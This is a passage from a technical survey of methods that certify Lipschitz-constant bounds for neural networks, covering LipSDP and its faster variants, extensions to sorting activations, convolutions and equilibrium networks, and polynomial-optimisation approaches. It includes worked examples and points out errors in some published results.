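The product bound reduces each layer to a single number, so it ignores how one layer's weights align with the next layer's. Semidefinite programs keep the whole weight matrices and use the fact that every activation's slope stays between two known numbers. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the standard method of this kind.

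### From a slope range to a quadratic inequality

A one-variable activation φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if

α ≤ (φ(u) − φ(v))/(u − v) ≤ β for all u ≠ v.

Write Δ = u − v for the change in a neuron's input and e = φ(u) − φ(v) for the change in its output. The restriction puts e between αΔ and βΔ, so

(e − αΔ)(βΔ − e) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality relating the change in the input to the change in the output. For ReLU and tanh, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, it becomes e(Δ − e) ≥ 0, which means that the output change e lies between 0 and the input change Δ.

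### The matrix inequality

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, whose activation φ has slopes between 0 and 1. For any two inputs, let d be their difference and e the vector of changes in the hidden neurons' outputs. The biases cancel, so the hidden neurons' inputs change by W₀d and the network's output changes by W₁e. If ‖W₁e‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² for every pair of inputs, then the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ.

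To prove such an inequality, LipSDP gives each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and adds up the constraints with these weights:

S = Σ 2λᵢ eᵢ((W₀d)ᵢ − eᵢ).

The network can only produce changes for which S ≥ 0. It is therefore enough to find multipliers for which

ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₁e‖² − S ≥ 0

for all vectors d and e, including combinations that the network never produces. The left side is a quadratic form in the entries of d and e, and its matrix is

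```
P = [  ρI        −W₀ᵀT       ]
    [ −TW₀     2T − W₁ᵀW₁    ]
```

where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. A quadratic form is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Since P depends linearly on ρ and the multipliers, minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), and a solver can find its global minimum. The proof doesn't need the minimum, however. Any ρ and multipliers that satisfy the condition certify √ρ.

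For a general slope range, the top-left block becomes ρI + 2αβW₀ᵀTW₀, and the off-diagonal blocks gain a factor of α + β. Each further hidden layer adds its own changes and its own constraints. With two hidden layers and slopes between 0 and 1, the matrix is

```
[  ρI        −W₀ᵀT₁       0          ]
[ −T₁W₀       2T₁        −W₁ᵀT₂      ]
[  0         −T₂W₁     2T₂ − W₂ᵀW₂   ]
```

The zeros appear because each constraint involves only two neighbouring layers. Several of the faster methods below rely on them.

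The proof requires affine layers separated by elementwise activations with a known slope range. A convolution qualifies when written as a matrix, but Fazlyab and colleagues leave the use of its structure to future work. The bound is for the Euclidean norm, and converting it to another norm can make it much larger. For example, measuring MNIST images in the ℓ∞ norm multiplies the bound by √784 = 28.

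### The running example by hand

The network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has two hidden neurons, whose outputs change by e₁ and e₂ when the input changes by d. The constraints are e₁(2d − e₁) ≥ 0 and e₂(d − e₂) ≥ 0, and the output changes by e₁ − e₂. With multipliers 1 and 2 and ρ = 4,

4d² − (e₁ − e₂)² = 2e₁(2d − e₁) + 4e₂(d − e₂) + (2d − e₁ − e₂)² + 2e₂².

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The constraints make the first two terms on the right non-negative, and the last two are squares, so (e₁ − e₂)² ≤ 4d². This certifies a Lipschitz bound of 2. The product bound is 3.16, and the true constant is 1.

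No other multipliers give a smaller bound, because the changes d = 1, e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 0 satisfy both constraints and change the output by 2. These changes correspond to the first neuron being on and the second off. The constraints allow this combination because they contain no information about which inputs produce which slopes.

Kuang and colleagues use the general form σ(μx) − σ(λx), with μ > λ > 0, to show how much the slope range affects the bound. If σ is the identity, the constant is μ − λ. If the slopes can be anything between −1 and 1, the best bound is μ + λ, and if they lie between 0 and 1, it is μ. For the running example, these values are 1, 3 and 2. For a leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs, LipSDP gives 2 − a, which approaches the true constant of 1 as a approaches 1.

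LipSDP can never return less than K, the largest norm the Jacobian could have if every activation's slope varied freely over its range, because any such choice of slopes satisfies all the constraints. But it can return slightly more. One example is a network that adds the outputs of three ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. At almost every input, one or two neurons are on, and the sum of their weight vectors has length 1. The true constant and K are both 1, but the best multipliers (3/2 for each neuron) give about 1.06. The gap comes from the S-procedure, which proves one quadratic inequality from a weighted sum of others and can miss the best bound even when the constraints imply it.

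Fazlyab and colleagues compared methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers. LipSDP's bounds were smaller than those of SeqLip and the averaged-operator method, and they report that LipSDP's bounds almost coincide with the true constants. In place of the true constant, they used ‖W_ℓ ⋯ W₀‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound. This norm is a lower bound on K, since it corresponds to having every neuron on, but it can exceed the true constant, as in the dead-neuron example, where it is a million and the true constant is 0. The comparison is therefore good evidence that LipSDP comes close to K on these networks, but it doesn't show how far K is from the true constant.

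### Which activations have a slope range

| Activation | Smallest slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope a < 1 for negative inputs | a | 1 |
| Tanh | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 1/4 |
| ELU, with α(eˣ − 1) for negative inputs | 0 | the larger of 1 and α |
| GELU | −0.129 | 1.129 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The slope ranges for GELU and SiLU are rounded outwards, so they are safe to use in a proof. A range that is too wide gives a valid but looser bound. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with slopes from 0 to 1, which multiplies both LipSDP's bound and the product bound by 4 for every sigmoid layer.

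Their definition also requires α ≥ 0, which rules out GELU and SiLU because both functions decrease over part of the negative axis. The derivation doesn't need this condition, because the inequality (e − αΔ)(βΔ − e) ≥ 0 holds whatever the signs of α and β. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) states the theorem without it and also allows a different slope range for every neuron.

LipSDP can handle SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), because it treats the product as a function of one variable. The gate x · sigmoid(y), where x and y come from different neurons, has no finite slope range because its slope with respect to y, x · sigmoid(y)(1 − sigmoid(y)), grows without limit as x grows.

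Softmax acts on several values at once, so it has no slope range in this sense either. But it is the gradient of the convex function log(Σ exp xᵢ). Fazlyab and colleagues use this to derive the inequality eᵀ(Δ − e) ≥ 0, where Δ and e are the vectors of changes in softmax's inputs and outputs. This single inequality covers all the entries, so they must share one multiplier. MaxMin violates the inequality whenever it swaps two values that change by different amounts, so it needs a constraint of its own.

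### Why multipliers must not link two neurons

LipSDP originally had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which allowed T to have off-diagonal entries and was supposed to give tighter bounds. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) credit Pauli and colleagues (2021) with the counterexample that shows this variant is invalid.

The idea behind the variant was that all neurons in a layer use the same activation. If two neurons receive u₁ and u₂ at the same input, the slope restriction applies to that pair of numbers as well, so

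(φ(u₁) − φ(u₂))((u₁ − u₂) − (φ(u₁) − φ(u₂))) ≥ 0

for slopes between 0 and 1. This is true, but it concerns values at a single input. LipSDP's matrix contains only changes between two inputs, and for changes the corresponding inequality would be

(e₁ − e₂)((Δ₁ − Δ₂) − (e₁ − e₂)) ≥ 0.

That inequality can fail. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −1 to 0. Then Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 1, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0, and the left side is −1.

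This error can produce a false certificate even for a network with two neurons. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both neurons' inputs always change by the same amount, so the false inequality reduces to −(e₁ − e₂)² ≥ 0, which would mean that the change in output, e₁ − e₂, is always zero. With a multiplier of 1/2 on this inequality, the invalid variant "certifies" every positive bound. LipSDP with diagonal multipliers gives exactly 1.

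The diagonal version is sound because each of its constraints compares one neuron with itself at two inputs, which is what the slope restriction covers. Fazlyab and colleagues show that constraints linking different neurons are also valid if one of the inputs, y, is fixed in advance. The matrix can then contain the actual values at x, including the biases. But the result only limits how far the output can move from f(y), so it isn't a Lipschitz bound for all pairs of inputs. The number of multipliers also grows with the square of the number of neurons.

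### The effect of ignoring biases

Like the product bound, LipSDP ignores biases. The network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 5) has the same weights as the running example, but its neurons switch on at different points. Its slope is 2 between 0 and 5, so its true constant is 2. LipSDP's bound of 2 for the running example is therefore the tightest that any method can prove from the weights and slope ranges alone.

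Kuang and colleagues use sine activations to show how loose LipSDP's bound can be because it ignores biases. The network sin(x) + sin(x + π) is 0 for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Without the bias, the same weights give 2 sin(x), whose constant is 2. LipSDP must therefore return at least 2 for both. With d such pairs of neurons, it must return at least 2d although the true constant is still 0, so the ratio between the bound and the true constant is unbounded. They add that these losses can compound across layers and grow exponentially with depth.

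### Making the program smaller

For a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) calculate that LipSDP requires computation proportional to n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. Their 2025 paper loosely describes the growth with depth as exponential, though it is polynomial.

On a CPU, Fazlyab and colleagues took 5 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and about 12 minutes for one with 3,000. They also bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the results. Splitting brings back some of the looseness of the product bound, because the program no longer captures how neighbouring pieces interact.

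Using one multiplier per layer instead of one per neuron also saves time. Fazlyab and colleagues call these versions LipSDP-Layer and LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer took 8 minutes on the layer of 3,000 neurons. On the running example its bound is 2.08, compared with 2 for LipSDP-Neuron. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves LipSDP-Neuron's bound unchanged, because the neuron's multiplier can absorb the factor. LipSDP-Neuron's bound is therefore never worse than the best rescaled product bound, but LipSDP-Layer has neither guarantee.

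**Chordal methods** use the zeros in the matrix to replace one large condition with many small ones, without losing accuracy. If a matrix has non-zero blocks only on and next to its diagonal, it has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices with no negative eigenvalues, each covering two neighbouring layers. Xue and colleagues published one such method, Chordal-LipSDP, in 2022. Its setting τ adds links between neurons, but Xu and Sivaranjani warn that only τ = 0 gives valid bounds.

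**LipDiff** (Wang et al., 2024) turns the SDP into a problem of minimising an expression that involves a largest eigenvalue. Standard deep-learning software can minimise this expression with gradient steps on a GPU.

**ECLipsE** processes the network one layer at a time, much as Gaussian elimination removes one variable at a time. Let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer i, on a slightly different scale from T. Starting from M₀ = I, the method computes

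Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ W_{i−1} M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_{i−1}ᵀ Λᵢ.

If every Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of ‖W_ℓ M_ℓ⁻¹ W_ℓᵀ‖ is a certified bound for a network with ℓ hidden layers. The large matrix would give the same bound for the same multipliers. ECLipsE loses tightness because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, solving a small SDP at each layer that minimizes ‖Wᵢ Mᵢ⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ‖ without using any later weights.

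ECLipsE-Fast avoids SDPs by using a single multiplier for each layer, given by 2/‖W_{i−1} M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_{i−1}ᵀ‖. This reduces the computational complexity from nm⁴ for ECLipsE to nm³. The running example has one hidden layer, so ECLipsE's small SDP is the whole problem, and it gives a bound of 2. ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.35. Neither method's bound can exceed the product bound on any network.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on ReLU networks with random weights and 80 neurons per layer, with a limit of 15 minutes. Bounds are fractions of the product bound, so lower is better:

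| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 100 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.765 | 303 s | none | over the limit |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.878 | 125 s | none | over the limit |
| LipDiff | 1.725 | 22 s | none | over the limit |
| ECLipsE | 0.765 | 28 s | 0.557 | 157 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.881 | 0.05 s | 0.751 | 0.14 s |

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer barely loosened the bound here, with ECLipsE's only 0.05 per cent above LipSDP-Neuron's at 20 layers. Width is a bigger obstacle. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE took more than 30 minutes once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at a width of 1,000. All the methods gave similar bounds on three-layer MNIST networks, so speed matters more than the choice of multipliers for shallow networks like these.

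LipDiff did badly in these tests even though it ran on two GPUs and the other methods ran on a laptop. With 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was more than two million times the product bound. The developers of a competing method ran these tests on random networks, so the results are weak evidence of how LipDiff performs on the networks it was designed for.

One column of results from the same experiments is probably wrong. Xu and Sivaranjani report that the averaged-operator method of Combettes and Pesquet was the most accurate on small networks, which conflicts with Fazlyab and colleagues' results. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, they list a product bound of 1.020 and an averaged-operator bound of 0.469. But for one hidden ReLU layer, the averaged-operator bound is half the product bound plus a non-negative term, so it can't be less than 0.510. Doubling the listed averaged-operator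 bounds makes them almost identical to the LipSDP-Layer values throughout the table, which suggests they are missing a factor of 2.

### Narrower slope ranges on a local region

All these bounds are global. ECLipsE-Gen-Local gives a tighter bound on a ball around one input by narrowing each neuron's slope range to the slopes that can occur there. For example, tanh has slopes between 0 and 1 over all inputs, but only between about 0.07 and 0.42 when its input is between 1 and 2. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing a range never loosens the optimal bound of the full SDP.

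The method finds the ranges during the same pass through the layers. Before it reaches layer i, it has computed M_{i−1}. The square roots of the diagonal entries of W_{i−1} M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_{i−1}ᵀ are Lipschitz bounds for the inputs of the individual neurons in that layer. If a neuron's input has bound L and the ball has radius r, that input stays within rL of its value at the centre. The method then looks up the activation's smallest and largest slopes on that interval and uses them in the next step.

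In the running example, the first neuron's input is 4 at x = 2 and has Lipschitz bound 2, so it stays between 2 and 6 on the ball of radius 1 around that point. The second neuron's input stays between 1 and 3. Both ReLUs therefore have slope exactly 1 on this ball, and suitable multipliers bring the SDP's bound as close as desired to the true constant, 1. On a ball that contains 0 in its interior, both slope ranges are still 0 to 1 and the bound is still 2.

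Biases now matter, because they affect each neuron's value at the centre of the ball. In the network sin(x) + sin(x + π), one slope is close to 1 and the other close to −1 on a small ball around 0, so the bound falls towards 0 as the ball shrinks. On a large ball, the slope ranges widen again and this advantage disappears.

ECLipsE requires a smallest slope of 0, but it can handle leaky ReLU if you widen the activation's slope range to start at 0. All the new algorithms except the fastest accept any slope range. The fastest uses a formula instead of an SDP, as ECLipsE-Fast does, and needs a range that doesn't contain both negative and positive slopes. GELU and SiLU have slopes of both signs, so they fail this condition globally, but they can meet it on a small region where the slope doesn't change sign.

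Some of the slope formulas printed in the paper need correcting before use. For tanh on an interval from a to b, it gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). This is wrong if the interval contains 0, where the slope reaches 1. On the interval from −1 to 2, the formula gives 0.42, and a program using this value could return a number below the true Lipschitz constant. The printed lower slope for ELU is also wrong for negative inputs. On an interval from a to b with b < 0, the slopes run from αeᵃ to αeᵇ, where α is ELU's parameter.

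## Extending optimisation-based certificates to other activations and layers

Later methods extend LipSDP to other activations, layers and norms by changing the constraints but keeping the same kind of proof. Adding an activation or layer requires a quadratic inequality that relates changes in its inputs to changes in its outputs. If that inequality allows changes the layer can never produce, the bound becomes looser.

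### Activations that sort or reflect

GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups of equal size and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, and turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). The Householder activation also works on groups, using a learned unit vector v. It leaves a group x unchanged if vᵀx > 0, and otherwise reflects it to x − 2(vᵀx)v. With v = (1/√2, −1/√2), the reflection swaps the two entries of a pair, so MaxMin is also a special case of Householder.

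These activations rearrange or reflect small input changes without shrinking them, whereas an inactive ReLU reduces them to zero. This makes the activations popular in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

LipSDP's slope constraint doesn't apply to sorting activations such as MaxMin. MaxMin leaves (3, 0) as it is and turns (3, 5) into (5, 3). The first input is 3 in both cases, but the first output rises from 3 to 5, and no slope range, however wide, allows an output to change when its input doesn't.

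One way around this is to rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). But *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives a bound of √2 for MaxMin alone, whose true constant is 1. The two ReLUs receive opposite inputs, so one is on whenever the other is off. LipSDP does not account for this link and allows both to be off. Both outputs would then equal b, and changing b by 1 would move the output vector by √2.

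### Using the fact that sorting preserves sums

For one group, let Δ be the vector of changes in the inputs and e the vector of changes in the outputs. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, so ‖e‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖². It also leaves the sum of the group unchanged, so Σe = ΣΔ. Pauli and colleagues use the second fact in quadratic form:

(ΣΔ)² = (Σe)² = (ΣΔ)(Σe).

The multiplier on the inequality must be non-negative, as in LipSDP. Multipliers on the equalities can have either sign, because the terms they multiply are zero. For Householder activations, the part of x perpendicular to v replaces the sum, since a reflection changes only the part along v.

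For feedforward networks, Pauli and colleagues keep only ‖e‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² and (Σe)² = (ΣΔ)². This splits the large matrix condition into one small condition per layer, and they report that the simplification did not change the bounds in their tests. Solving the simplified program is equivalent to finding the best rescaling of the product bound, with one factor for each group's sum and another for the rest of the group.

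The simplification can loosen the bound on other networks, including the running example. Since ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), the example equals max(2x, 0) − max(x, 0), a network with the two MaxMin pairs (2x, 0) and (x, 0). When x rises by 1, the inputs of the pairs change by (2, 0) and (1, 0). The simplified constraints allow the outputs to change by (2, 0) and (−1, 0), which have the same lengths and squared sums as the input changes, so the network's output could change by 3. Under the full constraints, the changes in the outputs of the pair (x, 0) must sum to 1 and have length at most 1, so the larger output can't fall. The simplified program gives a bound of 3, while the full program gives 2, the same as LipSDP on the ReLU version.

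Pauli and colleagues did see such a loss on residual networks. For one with five layers of 64 units, the simplification raised the bound from 31.40 to 34.64, still below the product bound of 53.25.

They also tested feedforward MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. These are some of the Euclidean bounds:

| Layers and units per layer | Largest sampled Jacobian norm | New constraints | LipSDP on the ReLU version | Product |
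|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 5 × 64 | 232.2 | 386.8 | 623.4 | 520.7 |
| 8 × 64 | 257.6 | 722.3 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 × 128 | 536.0 | 24,271 | none | 74,167 |

The new constraints always gave a tighter bound than the product, while the ReLU version gave a looser one on all three networks in the table for which they computed it. For the smallest network, they tried every combination of swaps, including combinations that no input produces, and got 22.02. The new bound is therefore nearly as good as possible for a method that ignores which inputs cause which swaps. At 18 layers, the new bound took five minutes to compute and is 45 times the sampled lower bound, but nobody knows how much of that gap is due to the new bound being loose.

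Their additional results list an upper bound of 64.06 and a sampled lower bound of 68.40 for a five-layer network with 64 units, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so one of them must be wrong.

### Convolutions, pooling and residual connections

LipSDP can handle a convolution written out as one large matrix, but the program soon becomes too big. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) presents GLipSDP, which avoids building this matrix and replaces LipSDP's single large condition with one condition per layer.

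At each point between layers, GLipSDP assigns a matrix X with no negative eigenvalues and measures a change d by dᵀXd. Each layer must satisfy a condition ensuring that this measure does not grow from the layer's input to its output. X is γ²I at the network's input and I at its output, so the conditions together prove that γ is a Lipschitz bound. For a fully connected layer with weights W, the condition is that X_in − WᵀX_out W has no negative eigenvalues. The GLipSDP paper proves that the method's best bound is as tight as LipSDP's on fully connected networks.

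For a convolution, they borrow a description from control theory, in which a system carries a state from one step to the next. Take the one-dimensional filter (1, 2, 1), whose output at position i is uᵢ + 2uᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ₋₂. Its state is the pair of previous inputs, and the rule for updating the state is the same at every position. Let u, x and y now stand for the changes in the input, state and output between two signals. The proof looks for a matrix P with no negative eigenvalues such that

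xᵢᵀPxᵢ + uᵢᵀX_in uᵢ ≥ xᵢ₊₁ᵀPxᵢ₊₁ + yᵢᵀX_out yᵢ

holds for every possible state and input. Adding up the inequality over all positions cancels the P terms, because the state is zero at the start and each later term appears once on either side. What remains is the condition for the whole layer. Images need two states, one passed along the rows and one along the columns.

The size of the condition depends on the filter and the number of channels, but not on the size of the image. A 3 × 3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels needs a matrix with 80 rows, while the same layer written out for a 14 × 14 image has 3,136 inputs. However, X has to be the same at every position and can't link different positions, which can loosen the bound. In two dimensions, the condition with P can also lose accuracy.

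Other common layers need only small additions:

- **Padding.** The proof assumes enough zero padding to keep every non-zero output. With less padding the layer returns only part of that output, so the bound still holds.
- **Strides.** A convolution that moves two pixels at a time becomes an ordinary one if each 2 × 2 block of pixels is treated as a single pixel with four times as many channels.
- **Pooling.** If the pooling layer has constant μ, the condition is that X_in − μ²X_out has no negative eigenvalues. For max pooling, X must also be diagonal, because different channels may take their maxima from different pixels.
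- **GroupSort.** X must have the form that the sum and length constraints allow, with one number for each group's sum and another for the rest of the group.
- **Residual connections.** The changes on the skip path and in the branch go into the same matrix, so the proof can use cancellation between them.

An earlier example shows how much cancellation can matter. The addition rule gives a bound of 3 for the layer x − cW ReLU(Wᵀx + b) with c = 2/‖W‖², although its constant is at most 1. Let d be the change in x and e the change in the ReLU outputs. Since c²‖W‖² = 2c,

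‖d − cWe‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 2c eᵀ(Wᵀd − e) ≤ ‖d‖².

The last step is the usual ReLU slope constraint, summed over the neurons with equal multipliers. An SDP that keeps both paths in one matrix therefore proves the bound of 1.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer tested GLipSDP on a laptop. They compared it with splitting the network into pieces, bounding every piece with either GLipSDP or LipSDP, and multiplying the bounds. The table gives the better of the two split results.

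| Network | Data | GLipSDP | Time | Best split | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 201.5 | 126 s | 237.8 | 423.7 |
| 2 convolutional, 2 dense layers | MNIST | 7.04 | 909 s | 9.63 | 16.06 |
| 4 convolutional, 3 dense layers | MNIST | out of memory | | 556,400 | 16.2 million |
| 18-layer dense residual | MNIST | 7,265 | 59 s | 59,040 | 443,500 |
| 18-layer convolutional residual | MNIST | 362 million | 98 s | 97.8 million | 782 million |
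| LeNet-5 with max pooling | CIFAR-10 | 3,183 | 152 s | 3,135 | 4,876 |
| 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | CIFAR-10 | out of memory | | 12.1 million | 16.9 million |

The two networks on which the computation ran out of memory have up to 64 channels and a dense layer of 512 neurons, which is small by modern standards. On the convolutional residual network, writing out the convolutions as matrices gave a bound almost four times tighter than GLipSDP's, but took 21.5 hours, compared with 98 seconds for GLipSDP. GLipSDP's bound was also slightly looser on the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet-5. The GLipSDP paper suggests that its treatment of max pooling and convolutions may be the cause. Bounds in the millions are too large for most uses, even when they improve on the product bound.

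### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network has no fixed sequence of layers. Its hidden vector z is the solution of an equation such as

z = φ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input, and the output is usually an affine function of z. Solving the equation by repeated substitution is like running an infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer. Most bounds for ordinary networks get weaker with depth, so Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, use the equation itself.

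The equation must first have exactly one solution for every input. With a single neuron and the equation z = ReLU(2z + x), the input x = −1 has two solutions, 0 and 1, so the network isn't a function. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) ensures a unique solution by requiring that, for some fixed m > 0, vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v.

The same number m gives a Lipschitz bound. If x changes by d and z changes by e, the input to the activation changes by We + Ud. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, adding up the slope constraints gives

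eᵀ(We + Ud − e) ≥ 0, so m‖e‖² ≤ eᵀ(I − W)e ≤ eᵀUd ≤ ‖e‖‖U‖‖d‖.

The map from x to z therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖U‖/m, and this bound does not depend on depth. For z = ReLU(−3z + x), m is 4 and the bound is 1/4. The bound is exact because the solution is z = x/4 for positive x. The equation has a unique solution even though repeated substitution would not converge to it.

Equal multipliers are enough for this argument, but an SDP can improve on it by choosing a different multiplier for each neuron. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) applies the slope constraints in this way to a more flexible set of models. It also parameterises the models so that the bound always holds during ordinary unconstrained training. Pauli and colleagues point out that their sorting constraints can replace the slope constraints in that SDP.

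*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) modifies each operation to limit a different constant, the Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side with respect to z. If this constant is below 1, repeated substitution converges, but the sensitivity of the solution to x also depends on how x enters the equation.

### Bounds for the maximum norm

Converting LipSDP's Euclidean bound to the ℓ∞ norm multiplies it by 28 for MNIST images. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) avoids this conversion by putting the ℓ∞ norm directly into the SDP. The method assumes slope-restricted activations and a single output, such as the score of one class.

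The condition ‖d‖∞ ≤ 1 is the same as dⱼ² ≤ 1 for every input j, and each of these quadratic constraints gets a multiplier μⱼ ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights W₁, let e be the change in the hidden neurons' outputs and S the weighted sum of the slope constraints, as in LipSDP. The program looks for the smallest L such that

2L − 2W₁e ≥ Σ μⱼ(1 − dⱼ²) + S

for all d and e. For changes that the network can produce with ‖d‖∞ ≤ 1, the right side is non-negative, so the output change W₁e is at most L. Larger changes need no separate proof, because scaling d and e by the same factor preserves the slope constraints.

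Pauli and colleagues combined this approach with their sorting constraints. For the smallest MaxMin network, which has two layers of 16 units, the direct ℓ∞ bound was 202.8, compared with 632.5 from converting the Euclidean bound and 543 from multiplying the layer norms. Trying all combinations of swaps gave 153.2, so the direct bound is looser here than its Euclidean counterpart. For the network with eight layers of 256 units, the direct bound was 9,256, the converted bound was 17,978 and the product of layer norms was 1.13 billion.

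### LiPopt: slopes as free variables

Polynomial optimisation is another way to get bounds in the ℓ∞ norm. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduces LiPopt, a method for networks with one output. LiPopt replaces every activation slope in the network's gradient with a variable between 0 and 1, which turns the norm of the gradient into the maximum of a polynomial. That maximum is K, the largest norm the Jacobian could have if all slopes varied freely.

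To prove that λ is an upper bound on a polynomial p, LiPopt writes λ − p as a sum of products of the factors s and 1 − s, with non-negative weights. Each product is non-negative when the variables lie between 0 and 1, so λ − p is too. In the running example the gradient is 2s₁ − s₂, and the identities

2 − (2s₁ − s₂) = 2(1 − s₁) + s₂
2 + (2s₁ − s₂) = 1 + 2s₁ + (1 − s₂)

prove that it lies between −2 and 2. The best weights are the solution of a linear program, which solvers can handle at larger sizes than an SDP. Allowing products of more factors tightens the bound, which converges to K.

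LiPopt's theorem covers differentiable activations such as ELU and softplus, which leaves out ReLU. Its bound still holds for ReLU networks, because at almost every input their gradients have the same form as those of networks with differentiable activations. The method also needs a norm whose unit ball can be described by polynomial inequalities, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. If the activations' slopes have a narrower range on a region of inputs, using that range gives a local bound for the region.

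The main obstacle is the number of products. The products must have at least as many factors as the network has weight matrices. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 1.5 million products of up to two factors and 930 million of up to three. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by combining only variables that lie on paths to the same neuron in the last hidden layer. This helps most in convolutional and pruned networks, where each neuron has few connections.

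### Encoding ReLU exactly

Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, keep the link between a neuron's slope and its input. If a ReLU has input z, output y and slope u, then

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, and
u(u − 1) = 0, (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The condition u(u − 1) = 0 forces the slope to be 0 or 1, and (u − ½)z ≥ 0 selects 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Because z depends on the network's input and biases, this encoding uses information that LipSDP and LiPopt leave out. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 0.1) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. LipSDP and LiPopt can't prove a bound below 2, because they allow the first neuron to be on while the second is off. The exact encoding excludes this combination, which would require both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.1.

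The encoding doesn't improve the result for the running example, though. Both neurons have their kink at x = 0, where the constraints allow each neuron either slope, so the result is 2 again. Chen and colleagues prove that the chain rule's extra choices at kinks never make the result too small.

Solving this polynomial problem exactly takes too much computation, so they relax it to an SDP. They use a detailed relaxation for constraints that involve few variables and a weaker one for those that link many, such as z = Ax + b. They call the approach heuristic because it may not converge to the exact maximum. The result is still a certified bound, since weakening the constraints of a maximisation cannot lower its value.

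They compared their method with LiPopt on ReLU networks, in the ℓ∞ norm. In this table LiPopt uses products of up to three factors:

| Inputs and hidden neurons | Sampled lower bound | Chen and colleagues | Time | LiPopt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs, 80 hidden | 1.86 | 2.68 | 10 s | 4.68 | 71 s |
| 40 inputs, 40 and 10 hidden | 0.62 | 2.05 | 174 s | 3.57 | 6 s |
| 784 inputs, 500 hidden (MNIST) | 9.69 | 14.56 | 3.4 hours | out of memory | |

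LiPopt can give a tighter bound when it uses products of more factors. On a sparser version of the network with two hidden layers, products of up to four factors gave a bound of 0.85, compared with 1.16 for the method of Chen and colleagues, but took almost eight hours. On the fully connected networks, LiPopt with four factors ran out of memory.

Chen and colleagues describe these bounds as global, but for numerical reasons they restrict every input value to between −10 and 10, so in this report's terms the bounds are local, on a very large box. This makes little difference for MNIST, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. On a box extending 0.1 either side of one input, their bound for the MNIST network fell only from 14.56 to 12.70, and the computation took 5.7 hours.

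*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) extends the polynomial approach to equilibrium networks with ReLU. Its bounds were consistently tighter than those of Pabbaraju and colleagues, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Part of the gain comes from bounding the whole network at once, whereas Pabbaraju and colleagues bound the map from the input to the hidden state and then multiply by the norm of the output layer.

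## Bounding the Jacobian over a region of inputs

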